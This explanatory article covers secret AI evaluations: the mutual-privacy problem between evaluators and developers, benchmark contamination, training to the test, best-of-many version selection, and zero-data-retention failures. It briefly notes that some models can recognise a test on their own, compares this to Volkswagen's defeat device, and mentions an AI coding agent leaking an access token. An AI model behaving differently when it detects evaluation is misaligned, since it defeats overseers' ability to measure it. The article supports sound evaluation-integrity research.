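# Evaluating AI models while the test and the model both stay secret

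## Why evaluators hide their tests and developers hide their weights

An evaluation of an AI model is a test in which someone gives the model a set of tasks and judges the results. The companies that build models run such tests all the time. Outside bodies, including government institutes, nonprofit auditors and university groups, also run them, and their findings matter because they do not rest on a company's word about its own product. Here, "evaluator" means the outside body and "developer" means the company that owns the model.

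Evaluators hide their questions because a developer that gets them can train the model on them, by accident or on purpose, and a high score may then show only that the model was trained on the questions. Developers keep their weights from evaluators because anyone who has the weights can make a copy of the model that works as well as the original. But to run the test, the questions and the model have to be on the same computer, and whoever controls it may be able to access both.

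A language model takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and returns another, the response. The response depends on the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The inference code is the program that loads the weights and computes a response from them, and anyone who has both can copy the model. Most customers use a proprietary model without access to its weights, through an API (application programming interface), a service that accepts prompts over the internet and sends back responses computed on the developer's machines. A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the responses. The newest evaluation arrangements depend on an enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that the machine's operator cannot read it.

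Suppose an evaluator has written 1,000 questions and shown them to nobody outside its office, and a developer has one model whose weights have never left its data centre. The evaluator will mark each response as a pass or a fail, so the score is a whole number from 0 to 1,000. Both parties want to know the score. The evaluator also wants to reuse the questions on next year's model, which makes sense only if they stay secret after this year's test.

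### Two ordinary ways to run the test

The easy way to run the test is through the developer's API. The evaluator's program sends the 1,000 prompts, the developer's computers answer them, and the evaluator marks the responses on its own machines. Encryption protects the prompts in transit, but *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer's computers have to decrypt them in order to answer, so the questions reach the developer in plain text. (Most of the paper's authors work for Google or for OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software ran the 2026 pilots, so they are describing a problem for which they also offer a remedy.) The questions can leak even if nobody cheats, because an engineer may keep a routine log of traffic and a colleague may add that log to a training set a year later.

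Some developers promise certain customers zero data retention, meaning they will not store prompts and responses. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, found it unclear whether outside evaluators get such terms, or whether anyone could check that a developer keeps to them. They report that the organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, responded by testing OpenAI's model o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and keeping their fully private set away from the API. Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), however, states that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept outside prompts confidential. That may well be true, but evaluators cannot tell from outside whether it is.

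Alternatively, the developer can give the evaluator the weights and the inference code. The evaluator then runs the model on its own machines, and the test questions stay there. This is easy with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for download. The developer of a proprietary model would be handing over an expensive file that it cannot take back. Bucknall and his co-authors put the training cost of the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars in early 2025. They also worry that a thief could steal the weights from a careless evaluator and put them to harmful use.

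According to Trask and colleagues, evaluators sometimes receive a model's weights for tests that require access to its internals, such as its internal activity while it runs. This access goes mainly to people with close ties to the developer, such as its own employees. The researchers know of no case in which a developer gave an external evaluator a readable copy of frontier weights just to protect a benchmark.

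| Arrangement | Who can read the prompts | Who can read the weights | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator uses the developer's API | Evaluator and developer | Developer | Evaluator |
| Developer hands over the weights | Evaluator | Developer and evaluator | Developer |
| Mutual secrecy | Evaluator | Developer | Neither, while the protection holds |

Under mutual secrecy, the last row of the table, the developer does not see the test and the evaluator does not see the weights. Without it, one party has to reveal its secret to the other, and in practice this is nearly always the evaluator, because of bargaining power more than technology. Bucknall and colleagues observe that outside testing has mostly been voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can walk away without penalty. They warn that a badly drafted law requiring developers to submit to testing could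 give evaluators the stronger bargaining position and leave the weights poorly guarded.

### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne also supply the most careful definition of the conflict. Write M for the developer (their term is "model owner") and E for the evaluator. Each has a private set P, the part of what it knows that it wants to keep from the other. Each also has a required set R, the part of what the *other* side knows that it needs for the evaluation. A mutual privacy problem exists when

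Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅ and Pₑ ∩ Rₘ ≠ ∅,

that is, when the developer is hiding something the evaluator needs, and the evaluator is hiding something the developer needs. (In their own sentence of explanation Bucknall and colleagues swap the parties, and describe Pₘ ∩ Rₑ as a case of the developer wanting what the evaluator hides. The symbols mean the reverse.) If only one of the overlaps has anything in it, there is a privacy problem, but not a mutual one.

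Training data is one thing that evaluators want to see and developers want to keep private. An evaluator would like to search the data for copies of its test questions, because a correct answer means less if the model saw the question in training. The developer has commercial reasons to refuse, and perhaps legal ones, since the data may contain copyrighted work or users' private material.

The other overlap, Pₑ ∩ Rₘ, is less obvious, because the developer has no real need to know the questions. But a test may involve hundreds of attempts to make a model produce something dangerous, which would get an ordinary customer's account closed, and the developer may want to confirm that the evaluator is staying within the limits they agreed. The natural way to do this is to monitor the evaluator's traffic, which contains the test questions.

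Our two parties fit the definition if "information" includes access to a model. Bucknall and his co-authors use the word this way, counting access to a model or a dataset as information, along with facts and assurances. On that reading, the evaluator requires something the developer withholds, which is a chance to run the model where the developer cannot look on. The evaluator needs the model's responses to produce a score from 0 to 1,000, but it does not need to know the weights. The problem might therefore have a solution, because the computer must have both the questions and the weights, but neither party needs to see the other's.

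### What else each side hides, and what it must still learn

Weights and prompts are the most valuable secrets, but a workable arrangement has to protect several others. The developer's inference code, training methods and architecture (the number, size and type of the model's layers) can all contain trade secrets. Developers also guard their sampling procedures, which use extra computation to improve a response, and the details of their safeguards, which would help anyone trying to get around them. Ordinary test data can reveal some of this information. For example, an evaluator has good statistical reasons to ask for the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, because they reduce the number of repeated runs it needs. But an outsider can use the same probabilities to work out certain dimensions of the model.

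Evaluators may need to protect the scoring rule as much as the questions. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. If the developer learns that the evaluator will count only the share of harmful items the classifier catches, it can tune the classifier to flag nearly everything, which scores very well but makes the product useless. Their other example is Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and cut back the emission controls whenever the car was not being tested. Volkswagen knew the test procedure in detail, and Bucknall and colleagues reasonably suppose that it could not have written such precise software otherwise. They add that an AI developer would not need to detect the test, since it usually knows when an evaluator is testing its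 model.

Evaluators also need to hide the model's responses, because a long answer to a question about, for example, a specific software flaw reveals most of the question. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses in the 2026 pilots. Some test material is also dangerous in itself. It may be illegal or unwise for an evaluator to show a company questions about cyberattacks written with help from government specialists, even if the company promises not to train on them.

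Secrecy cannot be total, because the evaluator must learn the score and which model produced it. Developers often have several versions of a model, with and without safeguards, and one of them could submit a version with safeguards for testing and sell one without. This is among the easier problems that Bucknall and his co-authors list. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would let an evaluator check that the tested model and the released model are the same without learning anything about how either works.

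The developer needs to know that the evaluator kept to the agreed limits and protected whatever it received. Whether the developer also learns the score is negotiable. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the parties agree before the run whether one or both of them will receive the result.

Some people object to keeping the test secret from the developer, because developers know their own models best and may be able to improve a test they understand. Anthropic's staff made this point in 2023, after the evaluator now known as METR audited one of the company's models. When they read the final report, they realised they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues quote the remark and answer that the developer could offer the same help by telling the evaluator more about the model. The evaluator would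 sometimes waste effort rediscovering what the developer already knew, but the researchers think the evaluator's independence justifies this.

A second complaint, from the public, is that outsiders can't easily criticise a secret test. Truong, Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which public benchmarks foster trust but invite developers to train on the test, while private ones keep their integrity but require outsiders to take them on faith. Bucknall and his co-authors would address the complaint by having some body accredit evaluators. Accreditation would help with incompetent or dishonest evaluators, but it would do little about mistakes in the test itself, such as a wrong answer key, which readers would soon catch if the test were public.

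### The name "double-blind evaluation"

The builders of the 2026 system call a test under mutual secrecy a *double-blind evaluation*, meaning that the developer cannot see the evaluator's prompts and the evaluator cannot see the developer's weights. In August 2026 Stella Biderman, who heads the research nonprofit EleutherAI, objected that the term means something different in science and in peer review.

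She is right about the usage. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, defines blinding as keeping information about who received which treatment from people whom it might influence. Benjamin Franklin is usually credited with the idea. He exposed mesmerism as a sham by blindfolding people so that they could not tell when he was mesmerising them. In blinded peer review, the author and reviewer do not learn each other's names, though the editor knows both. NISO's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023) calls this "double anonymized". According to CoARA's *Double blind peer-review* (2026), the purpose is to avoid bias from the applicant's personal characteristics.

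In both fields blinding protects somebody's judgement, whereas mutual secrecy protects property and does not make the grading more impartial. In the pilot on Google's Gemini model, staff at the evaluator, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), decrypted and graded the responses themselves, knowing whose model had written them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) adds that AVERI took no payment for the work and refuses cash from frontier AI companies, but accepts API credits from several of them, including Google DeepMind. None of this suggests that AVERI graded unfairly, but "double-blind" here does not mean that the graders were unable to play favourites. Favouritism is a current concern in this field, and ICLR Blogposts' *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* is largely about private evaluators' financial incentives and conflicts of interest, and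 about biases that affect them even when they act in good faith.

Medicine has never used the term "double-blind" consistently either. The CONSORT guideline cites a survey of 200 trials, all reported as double-blind, that had blinded 18 different combinations of groups. *Who knew?* (Lang and Stroup, 2020) counts eleven kinds of people whom a trial might blind, from patients to statisticians, which makes 55 possible pairs. It recommends dropping the "double" and printing a table of who was blind to what. This advice also suits AI evaluations. For the Gemini pilot, the table would list that Google could not see the prompts or responses, that AVERI could not see the weights, and that nobody hid the model's identity from the graders.

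An evaluator could add the missing kind of blinding by running its 1,000 questions on several developers' models, then stripping the names from the responses and shuffling them before passing them to the graders. That would guard against favouritism whether or not the weights and the questions were secret. In a third use of the word in AI testing, "blind" describes the data. The US standards agency NIST launched a programme in July 2026 to test models on what PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* calls blind test data, meaning only that the models have not seen it before.

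## How leaked and targeted tests distort scores

People use a test score to predict how a model will do on questions that are new to it. Contamination makes that prediction less reliable. It occurs when the model's training data includes test questions or close variants, often by accident. Gaming is deliberately raising a score without improving the ability the evaluator meant to measure.

How far a leak inflates a score depends on the share of questions that leaked and on how much better the model does on them. Suppose 100 of the evaluator's 1,000 questions got into the training data, and the model answers 95% of those correctly but only 60% of the other 900. Its total is 95 + 540 = 635, or 63.5%. If the leaked questions are no easier than the rest, the score without the leak would have been 60%. Writing f for the leaked share, a for the accuracy on leaked questions and b for the accuracy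 on the others, the inflation is

f(a − b) = 0.10 × (95 − 60) = 3.5 points.

A rival that honestly scores 62% would rank below this model, and the evaluator could not tell why from the total alone.

### Public questions in the training data

Developers train language models on text from the web, where most benchmarks are also posted. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so for *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained their own models from scratch. They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems, into ordinary web text. The models were small, with 34 million to 344 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Up to 10 copies made little difference to the scores, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped to the maximum. Larger models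 gained more than smaller ones from the same number of copies.

The models had memorized the solutions. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell to the level of uncontaminated models, which is practically zero for models this small.

One copy of the test is about 1.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so a hundred copies made up about a fifth of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest's. Both shares are far larger than a developer would get by accidentally picking up a few copies among trillions of tokens. Schaeffer and his co-authors also found that training for longer on fresh text diluted the effect, and that larger models lost their advantage sooner. It is therefore hard to tell from this experiment how much a few stray copies would add to a frontier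 model's score.

A single copy did leave a trace, though. The researchers measured how badly each model predicted the text of the reference solutions, a quantity called the loss, and fitted the curve

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)),

where C is the computation spent on training and R is the number of copies. E(R) is the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited computation. The estimated floor was 3.594 with no copies and 0.0347 with 316. With just one copy, nearly all the models already had a lower loss than the floor for clean training. In other words, a model can be measurably familiar with a test well before its score improves.

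In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of familiarity in 31 published models. They used ChatGPT to paraphrase the questions in MATH and in GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, and compared how well each model could continue the original and the paraphrased text. In their worked example, a model correctly predicts the next five tokens 38.47% of the time on the originals and 21.52% on the paraphrases. This relative drop of 44% suggests that the model has memorized some of the original wording.

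About half of the models showed signs of leakage, but mostly from the benchmarks' training splits. These are practice questions that come with the test and that developers may legitimately use, as OpenAI had disclosed doing for GPT-4. There was less evidence that the test questions had leaked. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly continued every sampled passage in 223 GSM8K practice problems and 67 MATH practice problems, but in only 25 MATH test problems. The method also does not reliably distinguish a model that trained on both splits from one that trained on neither. Trask and colleagues cite this work as strong evidence of benchmark leakage in roughly half the models, which overstates the finding if "leakage" means leaked test questions.

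Another way to detect contamination is to write a new test just like the old one. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. The new problems closely matched the old ones. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People working under time pressure solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old.

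Some models nevertheless did up to 8% worse on the new set, with fairly consistent drops across the Phi and Mistral families. The frontier models of the time showed almost no drop. Their developers may have filtered the data better, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that memorised answers no longer helped. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for just one model. Even the contaminated models could do some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

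Contamination also affects the strongest models on harder tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports in public software projects. The model has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI, which created the set in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix, or specific wording from the task description, for at least some tasks. Because GPT-5 could see the answers during the questioning, another model checked that it had not revealed them.

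OpenAI did not estimate how many points memorization had added to any model's score, but it did find a reason memorization would help on this test. Of 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve reliably, 59.4% had faulty tests or descriptions. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the task description. A model that had memorized the published fix could pass that task, even though a skilled programmer would probably fail it.

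OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found only rare and milder contamination. Within eight months the best score on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, not because of contamination.

### Training on similar questions

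A model can benefit from a leak without having trained on the exact question. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) counts translated and otherwise transformed questions as contamination too. For example, some multilingual benchmarks are translations of an English one, and a model that trained on the English version may be able to reuse the answers in other languages.

Developers usually clean their training data by searching for strings of text that match a benchmark, which misses the same question in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such duplicates in the public training data of the model Olmo 3, searching 1% of its initial training text and all the data from its later training stages. They counted an item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the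 test question. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming contest questions, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The best of the standard filters they tried removed only 6.5% of the duplicates.

The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds. One exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and its "duplicate" is an ordinary function that does the same. Any large collection of Python code will contain several such functions. Whether training on them counts as seeing the test or just learning Python depends largely on how "seeing the test" is defined.

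The researchers' training experiment is more worrying for anyone who relies on secret questions. They wrote variants of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on them (fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data). Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the other half, even though the model had not trained on anything from it. When they diluted the variants to 4 in every 10,000 training items, their estimate of the natural rate, accuracy on the untouched half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

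Scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat, so the models seem to have become better at MuSR without becoming better at reasoning. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the gain on MuSR, because the related benchmark was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28%, when guessing would give about 24%. Spiesberger and colleagues also found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so their figure of 10 to 11 points is an estimate of what such a leak would do, not a measure of what happened to Olmo 3.

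Schaeffer's models, by contrast, did no better on reworded problems. They were at least twenty times smaller than Olmo 3 and were trained from scratch, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned capable models on step-by-step solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Larger models can probably learn the method for solving a type of question as well as the answers.

### Prompts kept from earlier tests

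An evaluator can also leak test questions by entering them into a model whose developer may train on user input. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research papers that had tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in the first year or so after ChatGPT's release. Of 212 relevant papers, 90 had used the ChatGPT website, whose terms, unlike the API's, allowed OpenAI to train on what users typed. The tests in those 90 papers sent OpenAI about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks, in some cases with the correct answers attached.

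The total is approximate, because the reviewers assumed that a paper had used the whole dataset unless it mentioned taking a sample. It also covers what OpenAI was entitled to train on, and outsiders do not know what the company actually used. Even a developer that wanted to exclude this material would have trouble finding it, because researchers wrap test questions in their own instructions and sometimes alter the questions, so a search for the original text can miss them. A promise not to store prompts solves the problem only if the provider keeps it, and some inference providers have retained data they had promised to delete.

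### Training and tuning for the test

Deliberately training on a test raises scores with relatively little data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six complete benchmarks. The model averaged 53.27% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.47% when it was trained on 15,000 ordinary examples instead. Honest training on 1.2 million examples brought the average to 61.18%, so cheating produced more than half of that improvement with about a hundredth of the data.

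*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) found that intensive training on the test raised accuracy by 1.9% to 78.7%, depending on the model and the benchmark. The models' ability to predict general text hardly changed, so a customer would have noticed nothing wrong.

A developer can also train for a test without having its questions, if it has enough similar ones. For example, the website Chatbot Arena ranks models by votes from users, who type a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and choose the better one. A developer that serves its model through its own API receives every prompt users send to that model, so it can collect many of them.

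In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested how much training on Arena data raises a model's score. They fine-tuned a model on three mixtures of data and compared its responses each time with those of the same other model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The fine-tuned model won 23.5% of the comparisons with no Arena data in the mixture, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Its scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively, so they fell slightly when Arena data was added. LMArena, which operates the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that another language model had judged ArenaHard, with no human votes, so the result does not show what would happen on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between the ArenaHard and Arena rankings, but that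 correlation describes models in general and may not hold for one tuned to the prompts.

Knowing the scoring rule can be enough to distort a score. Bucknall and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Tuning a classifier to flag nearly everything exploits a gap in the scoring rule, and coding tests have similar gaps. OpenAI's reviewers found faults in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, most often because the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. A developer that knew where those gaps were could train its model to do just enough to pass.

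Volkswagen's emissions software is the best-known case of a product designed around a known test. The engines ran cleanly in the laboratory, so the readings were accurate and better instruments would not have helped. The mistake was to assume that the cars ran as cleanly on the road. An AI developer could do something similar by running a special version of the model whenever an evaluator's account connects, and some models can recognise a test on their own.

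### Publishing the best of many versions

Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased versions of Meta's models and 10 of Google's on Chatbot Arena in early 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. The site did not publish scores for versions that a developer chose not to release, so a developer could test many and release the one that did best. Trask and colleagues write that Meta then published its top scorer. This is plausible, but Singh and colleagues could not see the private versions' final scores.

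Choosing the highest score inflates it even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each of 27 versions has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly, and each takes a 1,000-question test. Chance alone makes their scores vary, with a standard deviation of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) ≈ 1.55 percentage points.

The highest of 27 independent results lies, on average, about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The best version will therefore score about 63.1%, which is about 3 points too high. If the developer tested it again on new questions, its score would fall to around 60%.

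That calculation assumes that the versions make their mistakes independently, but they all answer the same questions and tend to fail the same ones. An easy test raises all their scores together without favoring any version. Only the questions on which versions differ can separate them. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 image classifiers and found that, on average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent.

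If any two of the 27 versions likewise differed on 15% of the questions, the variation specific to each version would have a standard deviation of √(0.15 / 2 / 1,000), or about 0.87 points. The winner would then score about 1.7 points too high. Versions of a single model are probably more alike than 66 classifiers from different research groups. If they differed on only 5% of the questions, the winner would score 1 point too high. A developer that sees each score before building the next version can raise its score further, because repeated scores reveal something about the test.

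How much this matters on Chatbot Arena is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but they report a gain of about 100 rating points from 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the simulation's results depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

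Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, which received scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena points out that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is just noise. That is true, but a developer that can pick its preferred result benefits from noise. (Neither side is disinterested. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which has models on the site.)

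LMArena's argument about new votes is a good one for its own site, where users keep testing the winner with fresh prompts. An evaluator with a fixed set of 1,000 questions can make this correction only by testing the winner again on questions it has kept back. Singh and colleagues recommend limiting the number of private versions and publishing every score. LMArena planned a milder rule. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, the site would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

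### Which of these a secret test prevents

There is little direct evidence that private tests hold up better than public ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined which of 60 benchmarks had become saturated, meaning they could no longer separate the best models, and found no meaningful difference between public and private tests. But only 4 of the 60 were private, and a test can also become saturated without leaking, because models have improved at the skills it measures.

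*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation of 13 benchmarks in which making the tests private reduced gaming on some but not others. For instruction following, the gap between the scores and the models' simulated quality grew in every run. The simulated private tests also weighted skills differently from the public ones, and the researchers did not check whether real benchmarks differ in this way.

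The case for secrecy therefore depends mainly on how each kind of distortion works. The table covers the case where the evaluator has never published its questions and the developer cannot read them during the test.

| How the score goes wrong | Does a secret test prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Public questions end up in the training data | Yes |
| The developer logs prompts during a test and reuses them | Yes, but only if the developer cannot read the prompts; an unpublished test sent through an ordinary API is still exposed |
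| The developer trains on the test questions deliberately | Yes |
| The developer tunes the model to the scoring rule | Only if the rule is secret too, and hard to guess |
| The developer tests many versions and publishes the best | No; the evaluator has to limit or disclose the number of versions |
| The model has already trained on similar material | No |

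## Protecting the test by contract, law and held-back questions

An evaluator that sends unpublished questions through a developer's API usually relies on a promise of zero data retention. The promise costs almost nothing to arrange and works with any model that has an API, but what it covers varies by provider.

### What zero data retention covers

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises that it does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request, that its staff cannot ordinarily review them, and that it does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in. These terms are fairly typical, and customers have to apply for them. OpenAI also offers modified abuse monitoring, which keeps customers' content out of the logs it uses to catch misuse of its models, with rare exceptions for images and files.

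Other providers set different limits on zero data retention. The French developer Mistral offers it only for "stateless" requests, which work without the provider storing anything afterwards, according to Mistral's *Zero data retention*. A list of exam questions would qualify, but a test in which the model works for hours on uploaded files may not. OpenRouter, a service that forwards customers' requests to many companies running models, defines zero data retention as "no routine storage" and lets providers keep suspected child abuse material for human review. It also does not count prompts held temporarily in a computer's working memory as retained.

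Some of the strongest models have come without a promise not to keep customers' data. In August 2026 Anthropic was keeping data for 30 days from business customers who used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Companies have a serious reason to keep records, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Unfortunately for evaluators, a test of dangerous abilities looks just like that kind of misuse. OpenAI is trying out a system called Private Safety Processing, which would look for such patterns automatically and send the company only a narrow warning signal. If it works, it would suit evaluators well.

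An evaluator cannot check any of these promises from outside, because a server that deletes a prompt and a server that copies it first will return the same response. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, counts safety auditors with private benchmarks among the customers who have a written policy but no evidence that the provider's software follows it. (His own remedy is software that he can prove does not retain data.)

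### Broken promises in November 2026

Reports in November 2026 revealed that several inference providers, which run models for customers, had kept or lost prompts they were supposed to protect. The reports concern ordinary commercial services, not evaluations, but they are still the best available evidence of how well zero data retention works.

Much of that evidence comes from the security company Dragos. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that Dragos planted "canary tokens" in about two million prompts. A canary token is bait that only someone who has read the surrounding text has a reason to touch. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), by the anoni.net community, each prompt contained a unique web address and fake login details, including keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. If somebody tried a key, Dragos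 could tell which prompt it had come from.

Dragos found that intruders had breached at least three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, the intruders copied every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, adds that the intruders even got requests the provider had rejected before any model ran, so they were probably reading traffic as it came in. In the other two cases, they took requests marked for zero data retention. HD Moore, who led the research, wrote that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside" (quoted by Constantin, 2026, in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). Test questions can therefore leak even when a provider intends to keep its promise not to store them.

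Some providers have since published their own accounts. Together AI traced a leak to an AI coding agent that had put an access token in a public code repository, which let outsiders download stored samples of prompts. At Phala, an intruder read requests even though the service ran on enclave hardware. Novita accidentally forwarded some requests to MiniMax, whose models it was offering. Cornelißen explains that when a prompt is forwarded this way, every company that handles it sees the whole prompt, but the customer's privacy setting binds only the first company.

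Dragos also found that systems at one Chinese AI lab opened the web addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. They did so for about two-thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or zero data retention. One secret link turned up in a company chat 24 days after Dragos sent it, and six devices opened it within two minutes. Dragos did not name the lab in its report. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, says Dragos identified MiniMax as a company that exposed users' confidential data even when they had opted out of storage.

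On 24 November, MiniMax published an explanation saying that its security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, saved them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. These included addresses from zero-retention requests. The company said it had switched this off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the saved addresses. It found no sign that anyone outside had received the prompts or responses. If this is right, the promise was broken through the routine operation of a security tool, without anyone deciding to break it. But an automatic scanner would not explain the link in the company chat, if that came from MiniMax too.

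In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced that it had dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints (each one provider's version of one model) from its zero-retention list. It removed some endpoints as a precaution, so 125 removals do not mean 125 broken promises. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Customers who chose from the list had been relying on a promise that OpenRouter had not checked with tests like Dragos's. It now plans to run such tests regularly and will require validation before an endpoint returns to the list.

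The clearest failure of a contract involved Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, and Fireworks AI, which ran some of the models in that software. Fireworks had promised by contract not to keep Notion's data. In late October attackers reached Fireworks's development machines through a cloud provider and took some customers' data. Cornelißen (2026), in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*, quotes Notion's admission that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". The attackers also took incomplete model weights from some customers. The risk of such theft makes developers reluctant to let anyone else hold their weights.

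According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks first reported the theft on 2 November, and Notion found only artificial test data in the stolen files. Four days later Fireworks warned that the files might also contain customers' data, and on 8 November it confirmed that they included transcripts of chats with Notion's AI. Fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected. The theft was the only reason Notion, a large customer with a written contract, learned that Fireworks had kept the data.

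These incidents don't show how often frontier developers leak test questions, because many of the requests went through intermediaries to companies running open-weight models. Using a developer's own API involves fewer companies, and Dragos considers this the smallest exposure available. Some risk remains, since one large US provider opened a secret address more than two months after a single request. The thieves were also looking for passwords and keys, and test questions are of little use to them. The questions are valuable to the developer, which receives them anyway.

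An evaluator could put canary tokens, which are links that send an alert when opened, in its own prompts. They would prove some leaks but could never rule one out, because an engineer can copy the questions into a training set without opening the links. The developer, or the model, might also recognize the test from a strange web address in the middle of a mathematics problem.

### What contracts do well

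Contracts remain the usual arrangement, partly because they need no special hardware and can cover tests that no one has yet worked out how to run in an enclave. They also work for models that use tools, read images or search the web. A developer that breaks a contract may have to pay damages, and its reputation would suffer if customers learned that it had trained on a test it had promised to delete.

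A promise not to store data can also protect it from third parties. When the New York Times and other plaintiffs asked a court to make OpenAI keep user content indefinitely, OpenAI told customers that the demand affected ordinary API users but not those with zero-retention agreements. By that account, the demand would not have made OpenAI keep test questions that an evaluator sent under such an agreement.

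A developer that logs the questions during a test does not contaminate that test's score, because the model finished training before the test began. Contamination becomes a risk when the evaluator reuses the questions on a later model. A contract may therefore be enough for an evaluator that plans to use its questions only once.

The contract is hard to enforce. To win damages, the evaluator would have to show that the developer kept the questions and put a price on the loss. Methods for detecting contamination give uncertain results even when researchers can examine a model closely, and an evaluator with only API access has less evidence to work with. The contract could set a fixed penalty or give the evaluator a right to inspect the developer's records. Either would help, but the developer would have to agree to it.

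### Rationing the questions

Since benchmark makers can't verify that their questions have been deleted, they limit how many they show and to whom. ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the ARC Prize Foundation's set of visual puzzles, has 1,000 public training tasks and three further sets of 120 tasks each. The first is public. The foundation uses the second, "semi-private" set to test commercial models through their APIs, accepting that the tasks will reach the developers' computers. It reserves the third, fully private set for a contest in which entrants submit their programs to run on a machine without internet access.

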